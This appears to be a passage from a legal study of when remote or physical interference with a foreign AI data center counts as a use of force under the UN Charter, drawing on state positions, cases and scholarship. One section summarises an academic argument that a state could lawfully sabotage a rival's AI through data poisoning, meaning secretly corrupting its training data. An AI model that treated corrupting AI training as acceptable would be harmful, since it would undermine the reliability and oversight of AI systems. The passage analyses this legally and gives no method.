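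Elsewhere in the Nicaragua judgment, the Court expressly declined to decide how a victim could lawfully react to intervention that possibly involved force, because the case did not require it to. Simma therefore cannot easily claim that the Court recognised a right to react with force, though it did not rule one out either, as his critics might claim. Paragraph 249 is compatible with his view but is poor evidence for it.

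His view has some support among specialists. In the commentary to Rule 22 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a minority of the experts argued that a state could respond with force to a use of force below the level of an armed attack. They were concerned that a state suffering a damaging computer attack at that level could otherwise not respond in kind. The majority held that countermeasures could never involve force.

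Schmitt and Johnson found in 2021 that no state had publicly endorsed Simma's suggestion, and that Australia, Finland, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States had all rejected forcible countermeasures in cyberspace. They expected that a state relying on his suggestion would almost certainly be condemned. These rejections are strong evidence against using force to pressure a wrongdoer, but weaker evidence against Simma's narrower claim, because a government can reject forcible countermeasures and still believe that its ships may return fire. *Guyana/Suriname* is also weaker evidence against that claim, because Guyana had used no force for Suriname to repel.

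Silence still weakens Simma's position more than his critics' because the Charter bans force and lists few exceptions. Anyone who claims another exception needs evidence that states accept it. Simma's separate opinion is not binding, and no other judge adopted this part of it.

### The gap, and the American denial of it

Simma's view matters only if some uses of force are too minor to be armed attacks. The prevailing view is that such uses exist. The United States disagrees, a position that Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, called "relatively isolated" in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* (2017). Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, although the response must still be necessary and proportionate. The United States can therefore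 respond to a small attack in ordinary self-defence, so it can reject forcible countermeasures without giving up any military option.

| What the victim has suffered | Prevailing view | Simma | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed attack | Self-defence, with or without allies | The same | The same |
| A smaller use of force | Countermeasures without force | Also limited defensive force, by the victim alone | Self-defence |
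| A breach that involves no force | Countermeasures without force | The same | The same |

How Iran could lawfully have responded to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear plant, depends on which view of the law is adopted. Schmitt and Johnson regard Stuxnet as clearly a use of force, but find no international consensus that it was an armed attack. If it was not an armed attack, Iran could not lawfully have responded with force under the prevailing view. Under the American view, it could have used necessary and proportionate force. Under Simma's view, it could have used limited force to stop the malware while it was doing damage, but could not have attacked an unrelated target in return.

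Robert Jennings, the British judge who dissented in Nicaragua, disliked the gap between a use of force and an armed attack. *Plugging the Gap* (Zweifach, 2012) quotes his warning that the Charter's drafters had expected the United Nations itself to use force against wrongdoers, and that this part of the system was missing. Without it, a narrow definition of self-defence means that in many situations victims may not answer force with force and nobody else will do it for them. An attacker can also exploit the gap by keeping each operation just below the threshold of an armed attack.

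Defenders of the gap reply that it prevents minor incidents from becoming wars. If every border shooting were an armed attack, the victim's allies could lawfully join in. Small incidents are also easy to misjudge. The United States retaliated three days after a missile hit the Sea Isle City. Sixteen years after the strike, with expert reports from both sides, the Court still could not find that Iran had fired the missile. The victim can also still respond with countermeasures that don't involve force.

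Simma's version answers part of this defence. It bars allies from joining in and lets the victim act only against whoever is attacking it at the time, which makes a mistake about who is responsible less likely. It doesn't help a state that identifies the attacker a month later, but by then that state has no attack to stop.

Sources disagree on how isolated the American view is. Schmitt and Johnson call it unique among states. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement by a group of experts on the law of force, reports that states are divided on whether an armed attack must reach some level of gravity. The manual also finds no state practice that clearly separates small border clashes from armed attacks, and notes that governments sometimes treat small uses of force as armed attacks because of the context. The two accounts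 may be describing different things. Few governments publicly adopt the American doctrine, but many that shoot back in a border clash probably call it self-defence without discussing whether the clash was grave enough. If so, they reach the result Simma wanted without using his argument.

Schmitt and Johnson describe a further risk that arises because the lower limit of force is uncertain. A state may decide that a hostile computer operation against it was not a use of force and respond with an identical operation as a countermeasure. If other governments classify the first operation as force, they will classify the response as force too, and the countermeasures defence will fail. Simma's view could then justify the response only if the state meant to stop the first operation while it was still under way.

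### Strikes since 2003

Governments have carried out several limited strikes since the judgment, and lawyers have asked whether armed reprisals are becoming acceptable again. In April 2018, a week after a suspected gas attack on the town of Douma, the United States, the United Kingdom and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites that they connected with chemical weapons. Britain relied on humanitarian intervention, a claimed right to use force to relieve extreme suffering. The United States and France emphasised deterrence and Syria's breach of the ban on chemical weapons. Simma's view could not have justified the strikes, because Syria had not used force against any of the three countries.

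Only three of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for Russia's proposed resolution condemning the strikes. That vote gives supporters of limited reprisals only weak evidence, because the eight votes against included those of the three attackers, and a government may decline to condemn a strike for political reasons without thinking it lawful. Britain chose a different and very controversial justification, which suggests that it did not expect a right of reprisal to persuade anyone.

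In February 2019 India bombed what it called a militant training camp at Balakot in Pakistan, twelve days after a suicide bomber had killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India described the strike as a "non-military pre-emptive action" and said the group was planning more attacks. Pakistan struck back the next day. In May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir, India attacked sites in Pakistan and said it had exercised a right to respond, pre-empt and deter. "Respond" and "deter" come close to the language of reprisal, but India cited pre-emption both times and did not claim that a state may take forcible countermeasures.

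Neither Indian strike fits Simma's conditions easily. India responded days after the attacks had ended, and its case against Pakistan depended on Pakistan's links with the militants. These cases show that other governments often tolerate a limited strike, which helps a state weigh the political risk, but they do not show that states have accepted either a right of armed reprisal or Simma's narrower right of defence.

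### Would it cover a strike on the data center?

Simma's view would not justify force in the invented case, where the host state merely refuses to stop the AI system. This refusal breaches the state's duty of due diligence, but failing to stop someone else's attack is different from carrying one out. His view also would not justify force if the host state had broken a treaty on AI safety or failed to inspect the site.

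The legal position could change if the host government acknowledged and adopted the attacks as its own, because they would then be attributable to the state under Article 11 of the ILC Articles. A minister's refusal to intervene would not meet that test, but an announcement that the attacks serve national policy and will continue might.

Suppose instead that the host state's army runs the system and uses it to burn out twenty pumps at a waterworks in the acting state. Nobody is hurt, and the city has spare pumps. Most lawyers would call the physical damage a use of force, but many would hesitate to call it an armed attack. The acting state is the kind of victim Simma described, and it could rely on his view to argue for using limited force if the attack is still going on.

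The acting state would then have to show that the data center is the source of the harm. If the system is sending commands to the pumps from computers in the building, the center resembles the missile launcher far more than the oil platforms. If the army only trained the model there and now runs it somewhere else, the center resembles the factory that made the missile, and striking it would not stop the attack. If copies are attacking from three sites at once, disabling one site may still help, but the state would have to explain what the strike would prevent.

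The size of the source also matters. Suppose the attacking system uses 500 of the site's 50,000 accelerators. Those 500 chips are worth $15 million and draw 1 MW. A missile that destroyed all the accelerators would cause $1.5 billion of damage to chips alone, 100 times the value of the chips running the attack, and would also destroy the hospital records system. Cutting the site's whole 100 MW supply would also affect far more than the attacking system, though it might do less lasting damage. Simma's strict version of proportionality would require a response confined much more closely to the 500 accelerators.

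Timing would often be the hardest condition to meet. A computer attack may last only a few seconds, and Simma did not allow a state to add up past incidents to justify a later strike. The acting state has a stronger case if the system is continuously damaging equipment, because a strike on the third day can still interrupt the attack. A strike on Thursday against an attack that ended on Monday would come too late, as the American strike did in October 1987.

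The state would also need evidence that the host's army was responsible, and the best evidence may be in logs inside the building. Code that matches the army's earlier operations would help, but matching serial numbers on mines did not satisfy the ICJ, and code is easier to copy than a mine. The acting state did avoid one American mistake by complaining to the host state about this site before acting against it.

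Finally, the acting state must have no adequate option short of force. It might be able to protect the pumps by blocking the hostile traffic at its own border or by pausing the attacking program remotely. If a remote pause does not count as force, the state can defend it as an ordinary countermeasure and does not need Simma's argument. If those methods fail and the state lacks the means to strike the site itself, Simma's view does not allow it to ask a better-armed ally to do so.

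## When does disabling a data center remotely count as force?

Lawyers classify a remote operation by comparing its consequences with those of a conventional military operation. The governments that have published detailed positions generally agree that malware can count as force if it wrecks machinery or injures people as a bomb would. They disagree about operations that stop equipment working without breaking it. An operation against an AI data center could fall into this disputed category, because an intruder may be able to stop the computers without damaging the hardware.

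### The scale-and-effects test

The scale and effects test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The Court used it to decide when a state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack and when it causes only a frontier incident. The Court was distinguishing serious violence from minor violence, and did not use the test to decide whether an act was force at all.

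The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same test to the lower threshold. Under its Rule 69, quoted in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. The Netherlands endorsed this approach in 2019, saying there was no reason to assess force differently from armed attack. Germany followed in 2021 and Sweden in 2022. The ban on force covers code as well as explosives, since the Court said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules apply to any force, whatever the weapon.

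Rule 69 does not settle the disagreement about how serious a conventional act must be to count as a use of force. CCDCOE notes an argument that very minor violence falls outside Article 2(4). It is therefore hard to say whether burning out ten chips with malware is a use of force, for the same reason that it is hard to say whether smashing them with a hammer is.

Remote disabling is harder to compare with conventional operations when nothing breaks, because few of them stop thousands of machines for a week and then let them start again. A naval blockade may be the closest. Brazil pointed out in 2021 that the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression includes a blockade of ports by armed forces, which need not destroy anything. A lawyer who favours a broad definition of force could argue that cutting a country off from its computers is similar. However, warships enforce a blockade by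 being ready to fire on ships that ignore it, and locking a server remotely involves no threat of violence. Brazil also urged caution about such analogies.

CCDCOE describes two other approaches. One is based on the means used, and could exclude malware that causes a nuclear meltdown. The other is based on the target, so any operation against critical national infrastructure would be force, which could include a harmless intrusion into a power company. Most governments look at effects instead, although Estonia's 2021 example of force involves both a critical infrastructure target and serious damage, injury or death.

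### The eight factors

The Tallinn Manual lists eight factors for cases where the comparison gives no clear answer. *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains seven of them, which come from Michael Schmitt's academic work. Norway's 2021 statement names the eighth, military character.

| Factor | An operation looks more like force if |
|---|---|
| Severity | it injures people, damages property or harms critical national interests |
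| Immediacy | its effects come too quickly for the two states to settle the dispute |
| Directness | few other events come between the operation and the harm |
| Invasiveness | it penetrates a well-secured system |
| Measurability | the victim can identify and count the effects |
| Military character | it has a close connection with military activity |
| State involvement | a state carries it out itself and does not merely support others |
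| Presumptive legality | it is unlike espionage, propaganda and other acts that the law on force does not prohibit |

The Netherlands stressed that these are not binding legal criteria. They help predict how other governments will classify an operation. The Manual gives no formula for weighing them against each other.

Severity matters most. In Schmitt's account, physical harm to people or property is always enough, and mere inconvenience never is. The other factors matter mainly between those extremes, and even many of them together prove little unless the harm is serious. Suppose the acting state's intelligence service breaks into the invented data center and freezes all 50,000 accelerators for an hour. The operation is immediate, direct, invasive, easy to measure and run by a state, so five factors count towards calling it force. Most of those factors would also be present if the service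 had only copied the center's files, yet lawyers generally agree that remote espionage is not force.

### Where governments draw the line

Few governments have said where they think force begins. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, counted 33 national position statements by July 2025, covering about a sixth of UN members, and found none of them comprehensive. Some governments require physical harm or mention no other kind, some accept that loss of functionality can be enough, and a few would consider severe economic harm. Several important statements only repeat the scale-and-effects test, so they could support more than one of these views.

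| State or body | What it has said can be force | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2012, 2020, 2021) | Death, injury or significant destruction | Whether anything less could ever qualify |
| Israel (2020) | Expected physical damage, injury or death | Operations without physical damage, which it may examine further |
| Thailand (2025) | Destruction or injury as grave as in a kinetic attack | How much loss of functionality adds |
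| United Kingdom (2021) | The same or similar effects as kinetic means | Whether a shutdown is a "similar" effect |
| Germany (2021) | Scale and effects comparable to kinetic force | The same |
| African Union (2024) | Comparable scale and effects | The same |
| Italy (2021) | Physical damage, injury or death | Loss of functionality, which it calls controversial |
| Ireland (2023) | Possibly a significant loss of functionality in critical infrastructure | How long or widespread it must be |
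| France (2019) | Effects like those of conventional weapons, and possibly non-physical effects | How to weigh its criteria for the latter |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly severe disruption of power, telecommunications or banking | How severe it must be |
| Netherlands (2019) | Effects comparable to conventional violence | Very serious economic harm, which it does not rule out |

#### Physical harm

The American approach is the easiest to apply. Harold Koh's 2012 examples of force were a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area, and plane crashes caused by disabling air traffic control. Defense Department lawyers said in 2020 that they consider whether the damage would be a use of force if a missile or a mine had caused it. Israel's example was hacking a railway's controls so that trains collide. In the American statements, however, officials said only that such operations would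 "likely" be force, and they did not say that everything else is lawful. A government planning a shutdown can cite those statements as evidence that physical damage is the clearest sign of force, but not as a promise that the United States would accept every shutdown that avoids such damage.

Thailand (2025) lists loss of functionality of critical infrastructure among the consequences to assess, but gives it little independent weight. Its examples are attacks on power grids, air traffic control and hospital networks that result in death, injury or significant material damage. It adds that disrupting essential state functions without physical harm is not by itself an armed attack.

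#### Loss of functionality

Governments that go further argue that the older concept of force was developed for a less digital world. Ireland said in 2023 that states should interpret the Charter in light of its object and purpose, even though its drafters may not have imagined today's dependence on computers. Italy reasoned that because societies now depend on networks, a state can interrupt essential services without damaging anything. In 2022, Poland gave deactivating a missile defence system as one example of a possible use of force, though this need not harm the equipment.

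France listed factors it would consider in deciding whether an operation that causes no physical damage is a use of force. They include the operation's origin, whether the instigator is military, how far the intrusion goes, the operation's actual or intended effects, and the nature of the target. France gave the example of penetrating military systems to weaken French defences.

These governments treat only some disruptions of service as force, and their examples involve national defence, critical infrastructure or essential public services. A data center that trains an image generator may not fall into any of these categories, even if its chips are expensive. Thailand, however, lists information technology among its critical sectors. In the invented case, the 2,500 accelerators running hospital records could therefore matter more to Ireland or Norway than the other 47,500. The acting state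 would reduce its legal risk by leaving that 5% of the site running.

Duration also matters, but no government in the table has given a number of hours or days. *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia, 2025) calls for states to clarify what kind of loss would be enough and how long it must last, but it does so when discussing the definition of an "attack" in the law of armed conflict. An attack in that sense is an act of violence during a war, and the definition determines when the rules on targeting and precautions apply. Colombia includes loss of functionality without physical damage in that definition. It says only that the threshold for force under the Charter remains open, so its position on attacks does not show that it treats every shutdown as a use of force.

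#### Economic harm

The Netherlands said in 2019 that it could not rule out that a cyber operation with a very serious financial or economic impact might count as force. Norway gave the example of ransomware or other digital sabotage against a country's banks that causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation. Finland asked in 2020 whether the collapse of a financial system could even be an armed attack, but left the question open.

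The history of the Charter counts against this view. Its drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, and the Dutch government's advisers wrote in 2011 that suspending trade or freezing assets had never been considered force. Supporters of the broader view can reply that a government imposing an embargo controls its own trade, whereas a government that hacks a foreign bank destroys something belonging to another country. The 1945 drafters were not thinking about the second situation, but their decision still makes it difficult to treat financial loss alone as force.

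In *Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States*, a 2026 student note, Garcia argues that force should include economic harm and non-physical attacks on critical infrastructure. She says the focus on physical damage leaves developing countries, which often have weaker computer security, with little legal protection. Her introduction describes the blackout of April 2025, when Spain lost power equal to 60% of national demand, and flights, metros and cash machines stopped. An investigation found a malfunction, but if a state had caused the blackout deliberately, Norway's statement would support calling it force straight away, while a lawyer taking the American approach would first look for deaths, injuries and wrecked equipment.

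The African Union, which represents many of the countries Garcia is concerned about, keeps the ordinary scale-and-effects test for force and relies instead on its strict view of sovereignty, under which any unauthorised access is unlawful (African Union, 2024). It warns that rules tolerating some harm would favour the most powerful states. Its approach protects a country from intrusion without increasing the number of incidents that might justify a military response.

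A broad definition of force also restricts the state that adopts it. Countermeasures may not involve force, so a government that regards severe digital disruption as force gives up such disruption as a countermeasure. Norway would therefore find it harder than the United States would to justify causing a nationwide shutdown. The United States has a reason to prefer a narrower definition, because it claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. If it also defined force broadly, it would be accepting that other states could respond with military force to a much wider range of American cyber operations.

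The difference can be large even when the financial loss is about the same. Suppose the acting state remotely burns out 1,000 of the 50,000 accelerators in the invented case, a loss of $30 million. If it instead freezes all 50,000 for a month, the lost use is worth about $25 million, assuming the chips last five years. Under the American approach, the first operation would count as a use of force much more easily than the second. Under the Irish or Norwegian approach, the second could be more serious if the hospital went without its records for the month.

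#### Recent statements

Statements made in 2025 have not settled the disagreement. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs affirmed in July that the ban on force applies in cyberspace. New Zealand updated its position before the same round of UN talks. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand takes an unusual view of sovereignty, under which the rule does not stop a state from taking necessary measures "with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors. That view could help a state justify briefly blocking a hostile program abroad, but it concerns sovereignty and does not change the definition of force.

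China, a likely host of large AI data centers, accepts that the ban on force applies in cyberspace but is reluctant to say exactly how, according to EU Cyber Direct. Governments are continuing the discussion in a new UN forum, the Global Mechanism. International law was on the agenda of its first substantive session in July 2026, according to a statement published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026).

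### Stuxnet, Shamoon and Viasat

Three well-known operations show how the views differ in practice.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Even a government that requires physical damage would therefore count Stuxnet as a use of force if it considered the damage serious enough.

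In August 2012, malware called Shamoon erased files on more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American officials suspected Iran, and Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, said the computers had been made useless and had to be replaced. A government that requires physical damage for a use of force would have to decide whether a computer is damaged when its parts are sound but its owner replaces it anyway. For governments that accept loss of functionality, the main obstacle to calling Shamoon force is that it hit office computers and oil production continued. Shamoon disabled about thirty times as many machines as Stuxnet but is the weaker candidate for force, so the number of machines is a poor measure of scale.

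On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. Viasat said the modems were not physically damaged and could be restored with a factory reset, though it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online faster.

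| Operation | If force requires physical damage | If loss of functionality can suffice | If severe economic harm can suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Probably force | Probably force | Probably force |
| Shamoon | Doubtful | Possible, but oil continued to flow | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Viasat, outside Ukraine | Probably not force | Possible if essential services failed | Doubtful |

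The table leaves Ukraine out of the Viasat case because an invasion was already under way there. Germany said in 2021 that a cyber operation may be part of a wider military attack, in which case lawyers can assess the two together. Russia's invasion was plainly a use of force even without the attack on the modems, so Ukraine is a poor test of when a cyber operation alone is force. The same would be true of a remote shutdown that coincided with air strikes on the same data center.

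### Why silence proves little

None of the victims is known to have formally called these operations a use of force. Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a summary of a book chapter by two American law professors, says that no state has made this claim about Stuxnet, although many lawyers have. In May 2022, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia for the Viasat hack and condemned it, but did not classify it as a separate use of force. Brazil said in 2021 that, as generally understood, no state had claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban.

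This silence may not amount to acceptance, though a government defending a shutdown might argue that it does. Silence can help to create customary law, but the International Law Commission said in 2018 that a failure to react over time may be evidence of acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Victims of cyber operations often do not meet the first condition, because they may not know who attacked them or may be unable to prove it.

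Governments may also have practical reasons for saying little. A government that announces it has suffered a use of force will face pressure to retaliate and may have to reveal how it traced the attacker. It may also want to hide how much damage it suffered. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that hostile software had caused problems in only a limited number of centrifuges, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that Iran had suffered a serious use of force. A government that carries out similar operations may not want to set a precedent that could be used against it. According to the Asan Institute, governments' published positions are also often vague or missing for strategic reasons.

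Stuxnet is the best reason not to infer from a state's silence that an operation was not force. It physically destroyed machinery, which even a narrow definition of force covers. Iran did not formally claim that it was a use of force, but few lawyers accept that it was therefore not one. Neither the United States nor Israel, which are widely believed to have been responsible, has officially acknowledged the operation or claimed a legal right to carry it out.

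States' silence still matters, especially when it lasts for years, because anyone who argues that the meaning of force has expanded needs evidence of that change, and a lack of complaints makes it harder to find. CCDCOE found limited state practice, as of 2022, to support the view that non-destructive operations against critical infrastructure are force. The acting state could fairly say that nobody has established that a non-destructive shutdown is force, but not that governments have agreed that it isn't.

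### The destroyed military servers

The closest official example to a disabled data center is a fictional scenario in Australia's *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, which it submitted to a UN working group in 2020. In the scenario, State B's armed forces use a cyber operation to destroy servers belonging to State A's military headquarters. State A loses contact with its naval vessels off State B's coast, and replacing the servers is expensive and takes several months.

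Australia says only that this "may constitute" an unlawful use of force, depending on whether the damage to the servers, together with the effect on military communications, was similar in scale and effects to a conventional operation that would be force. This is cautious, given that the scenario has nearly everything one would expect to point towards force. An army attacks a military target, destroys equipment, and cuts off ships during a period of tension.

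If the acting state permanently ruined the servers in a commercial AI data center, the physical damage and the months of replacement would be the same, but nobody would lose contact with a fleet. The case for calling the attack force would depend more on the destruction itself and on any services that failed as a result. If the data center trained models for the host state's army, the attack would be closer to Australia's example.

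In another scenario in the same document, State B's defence department disables the computers of State A's tax office and company regulator. State A has to postpone a tax reform indefinitely and loses significant revenue. Australia discusses this as a possible prohibited intervention and does not mention force, although its general test for force refers to damage to a state's "functioning" as well as to its objects. The two scenarios suggest that Australia takes destroyed equipment much more seriously than disabled systems, but it warns that the case studies do not show how it would respond to a real incident.

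### Can a state sabotage a rival's AI lawfully?

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, the law professors whose summary the Lieber Institute published, defend a more permissive view. In *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), they argue that the United States could sabotage China's AI development in ways that do not amount to force. They focus on data poisoning, which means secretly corrupting a model's training data so that the model learns the wrong things.

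Corn and Jensen first rule out the usual justifications for sabotaging a rival's AI research. Such research is extremely unlikely to be an armed attack, so a state cannot sabotage it in self-defence. It is usually not a prohibited intervention either, so there is no earlier breach to answer with countermeasures. The sabotage must therefore be lawful in itself. They think it sometimes could be, because data poisoning would probably not amount to a use of force and international law has no general rule against cyber sabotage, just as it has none against espionage. They accept that sabotage intended to dictate China's choices might be unlawful coercion, and they say they are not recommending such operations.

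Their conclusion about force is plausible for data poisoning. The computers keep running, and the damage may not appear until engineers finish the model and notice that it performs badly. Even then, they may struggle to distinguish the effects of poisoned data from those of ordinary mistakes. The harm is delayed, indirect and hard to measure, so three of the Tallinn factors weigh against calling it force.

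Those factors point the other way when a state disables hardware. If 50,000 accelerators stop at noon, the operator knows when it happened and exactly how many machines are affected. A program that overheats the chips also causes physical damage, which data poisoning does not do directly. Corn and Jensen say that the vast majority of cyber operations, including those that disrupt or deny access, would probably fall below the threshold for force. That supports putting a temporary freeze below the threshold, but it is a general prediction, and a government can infer little from it about a shutdown that lasts for months or affects a hospital.

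Even data poisoning can have physical consequences later. If engineers use the corrupted model to control a chemical plant and it causes an explosion, the sabotage looks far more like force. Australia would consider indirect consequences that the attacker intended or should reasonably have expected, and Thailand would consider foreseeable ones. Corn and Jensen describe a similar case in their history of sabotage. They say that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with software containing hidden malicious code, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. Peacetime sabotage is evidently not new, but secret operations are poor evidence that states consider it lawful.

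The claim that careful sabotage might break no rule of international law is more problematic, because it depends on a narrow view of sovereignty. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2016 speech that remote operations on foreign devices are not automatically unlawful, particularly if they have little or no effect, but that some operations short of force do break international law (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). France and the African Union take a stricter view, under which even a break-in well short of force is illegal unless the state has an excuse.

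In the hypothetical case, the host state's breach of due diligence may excuse the operation, but only if the operation does not amount to a use of force. The safest way to stay below that threshold is to leave the hardware undamaged, limit how long the shutdown lasts and keep the hospital's records available.

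## When does physical interference with a data center count as force?

A missile or drone strike on a data center in another country is a use of force, even if the attacker wants only to stop a dangerous AI system and has no interest in taking the host state's territory. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, gives a similar example, an AI-enabled drone that fires missiles at targets inside another state, and regards physical harm of this kind as the uncontroversial case. The strike might be lawful as self-defence, but it can never be a countermeasure.

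A strike with a small weapon can still be serious. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a drone carrying a fairly light explosive load can do lasting damage to a building full of servers, power and cooling equipment.

The harder cases arise when a state sends agents to smash some of the chips, cut the power line or take over the building. The agents could do far less damage than a missile, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 2(4) covers minor violence at all. If smashing ten accelerators is too minor to breach the Charter's ban, Article 50 does not stop the state from defending the raid as a countermeasure.

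### Does Article 2(4) have a minimum?

Olivier Corten, a Belgian lawyer who wrote one of the first detailed studies of how states apply Article 2(4), thinks an act must reach a minimum level of seriousness before the article's ban on force applies. When one state kidnaps a fugitive on another's territory or chases a criminal across the border, the other government often complains that its sovereignty was violated but does not mention Article 2(4). Corten infers that such acts break other rules but not the ban on force. He thinks whether an act counts as force depends mainly on whether the state acted somewhere it had authority to enforce its own law, and on whether the two states were already in dispute. An international fact-finding mission on the war in Georgia also accepted a minimum in 2009. It gave the killing of a single person, an abduction and the interception of a single aircraft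 as examples of incidents that fall below the minimum.

The American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell goes further in *The True Meaning of Force* (2014), arguing that Article 2(4) excludes minor force and that other legal rules, including the law of countermeasures, govern it. After American forces seized the terrorism suspect Ahmed Abu Khattala in Benghazi in 2014, she argued that a state may abduct a suspect abroad as a countermeasure if the local government has not made diligent efforts to arrest him. By the same reasoning, the acting state in the invented case could respond to the host state's inaction by sending a team to remove the servers that run the AI system.

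In *The True Meaning of Force*, the Belgian lawyer Tom Ruys (2014) replies to O'Connell's criticism of his earlier article. He says he knows of no evidence that states regard forcible abductions as lawful countermeasures. When Senegal failed to prosecute Chad's former president Hissène Habré, Belgium took Senegal to the International Court of Justice rather than abduct him. Ruys also asks where a minimum threshold for force would lie. O'Connell places a volley of drone missiles at a group of people within Article 2(4), but excludes the poisoning or shooting of one person. Ruys asks how a single missile fired at one suspect in a remote desert would be classified, and fears that "trigger-happy states" would call that a countermeasure too.

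His best evidence is a very small operation. *The Killing of Khalil al-Wazir by Israeli Commandos in Tunis* (Pobjie, Declercq and van Steenberghe 2018) describes how a commando unit broke into the home of al-Wazir, the Palestine Liberation Organization's deputy military commander, on 16 April 1988 and killed him and three others. The Security Council condemned the raid as aggression in flagrant violation of the Charter, and its resolution cited Article 2(4).

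Ruys concedes that other cases support a minimum level of gravity. But he gives more weight to governments that invoke the ban than to those that stay silent, because silent governments may only want to avoid escalation. Still, the Tunis raid killed four people, which is much graver than breaking ten chips. The raid shows that a small team can use force, but not that every act of sabotage by a small team is force.

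Buchan supports a minimum level of seriousness because applying the ban to every minor act would, in his view, trivialize a rule whose breach can have very serious consequences. He would consider how long the attack lasts, what and where the target is, which weapons the attacker uses and how much damage they do.

In *Prohibited Force*, Pobjie (2024) takes a position between the two camps. She agrees with Ruys that there is no fixed minimum, but she does not think that every minor physical act is force. She weighs several elements, including the effects, their gravity, the target and any hostile intention. An operation with only temporary effects might therefore count as force if it is serious or openly hostile, but might not if it is trivial. She finds too little state practice to say how governments would generally treat temporary interference. When North Korea jammed satellite navigation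 signals in 2016, for example, South Korea called it a provocation and a threat to its security but did not invoke Article 2(4).

The disagreement is of limited help to a state planning a countermeasure. Corten says that Article 2(4) clearly applies when a state takes even limited military measures and admits they are part of a policy against another state. He explains the Security Council's reaction to the Tunis raid partly by the poor relations between Israel and Tunisia. Because a countermeasure is openly directed at another state, a military raid on the data center would fall within Article 2(4) for both Corten and Ruys. Ruys adds that Corten, like most writers, rejects forcible countermeasures anyway. The state would have to rely on O'Connell's more permissive view, contrary to the positions of the International Law Commission and the *Guyana/Suriname* tribunal.

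### Sabotage, power cuts and occupation

Corten also considers who ordered and carried out an operation, what means they used, and whether they clashed with the other state's agents. On this approach, an operation by two intelligence officers with hammers is less likely to count as force than one by a platoon of marines with explosives, even if both destroy the same ten accelerators. He says Article 2(4) did not apply when French agents blew up the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour in 1985, because France used very limited means and was not trying to challenge New Zealand. The ship was private property, like most data centers. But the acting state in the invented case is openly in dispute with the host state, so it would struggle to argue that it was not challenging that state.

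Ruys objects to treating a raid as force only if it leads to a clash. Under that test, a raid on a data center would count as force if the guards shot back but not if they were asleep, even though the agents planned and did the same thing. His objection is persuasive because a government needs to know whether the operation is lawful before it sends the team. Resistance by the guards may show how serious the raid was, but it is a poor test of what the raiders intended.

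The acting state might instead call the raid law enforcement, arguing that the AI system was committing crimes against its computers and that its officers entered to seize the servers. O'Connell places some police-style force outside Article 2(4), such as firing across a ship's bow or bombing an oil tanker to prevent coastal pollution. In those cases, the coastal state may have some authority over the ship or an immediate interest in protecting its own shore, but a foreign data center stands on land that another government rules. Ruys argues that policing presupposes authority over the person being policed, which one equal state does not have over another.

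The host state's own courts may treat the officers as criminals. After American agents kidnapped a man in Milan in 2003, Italian courts convicted more than twenty of them in their absence, and the lead prosecutor called the kidnapping a serious crime against Italian sovereignty. Such a conviction shows how little a claim to be enforcing the law protects officers who act abroad without permission, but it does not settle whether the sending state used force.

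Cutting the power line is different because it may stop a great deal of computing while destroying little property. If the agents blow up a pylon, many lawyers would call that force even before considering the computers, because the agents used explosives and destroyed property. The loss of computing is less direct. Backup generators may start, and if they fail, the operator still has to decide how to shut the machines down. Pobjie thinks the harm must follow from the act with few steps in between. A lawyer who accepts this would give the shutdown less weight than the destruction of the pylon.

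Suppose the agents open a switch at the substation and leave. Nothing breaks, and an engineer can close the switch the next morning. This is much closer to a remote pause than to a bombing, although the agents have entered the country and violated its sovereignty. Under Pobjie's approach, the short duration counts against calling it force, while the involvement of a military unit, a blackout of the whole site or a clearly hostile purpose would count in favor.

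Soldiers could also occupy the building, turn off the machines and leave everything intact. Buchan does not regard merely sending troops into another country as a use of force, because he thinks Article 2(4) concerns harmful effects. He compares it to military aircraft entering foreign airspace without permission. In 1960 the Security Council declined to condemn American spy flights over the Soviet Union as aggression. The obvious objection is that the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes any military occupation resulting from an invasion, however temporary. Buchan replies that the definition was written to guide the Security Council, not to interpret Article 2(4).

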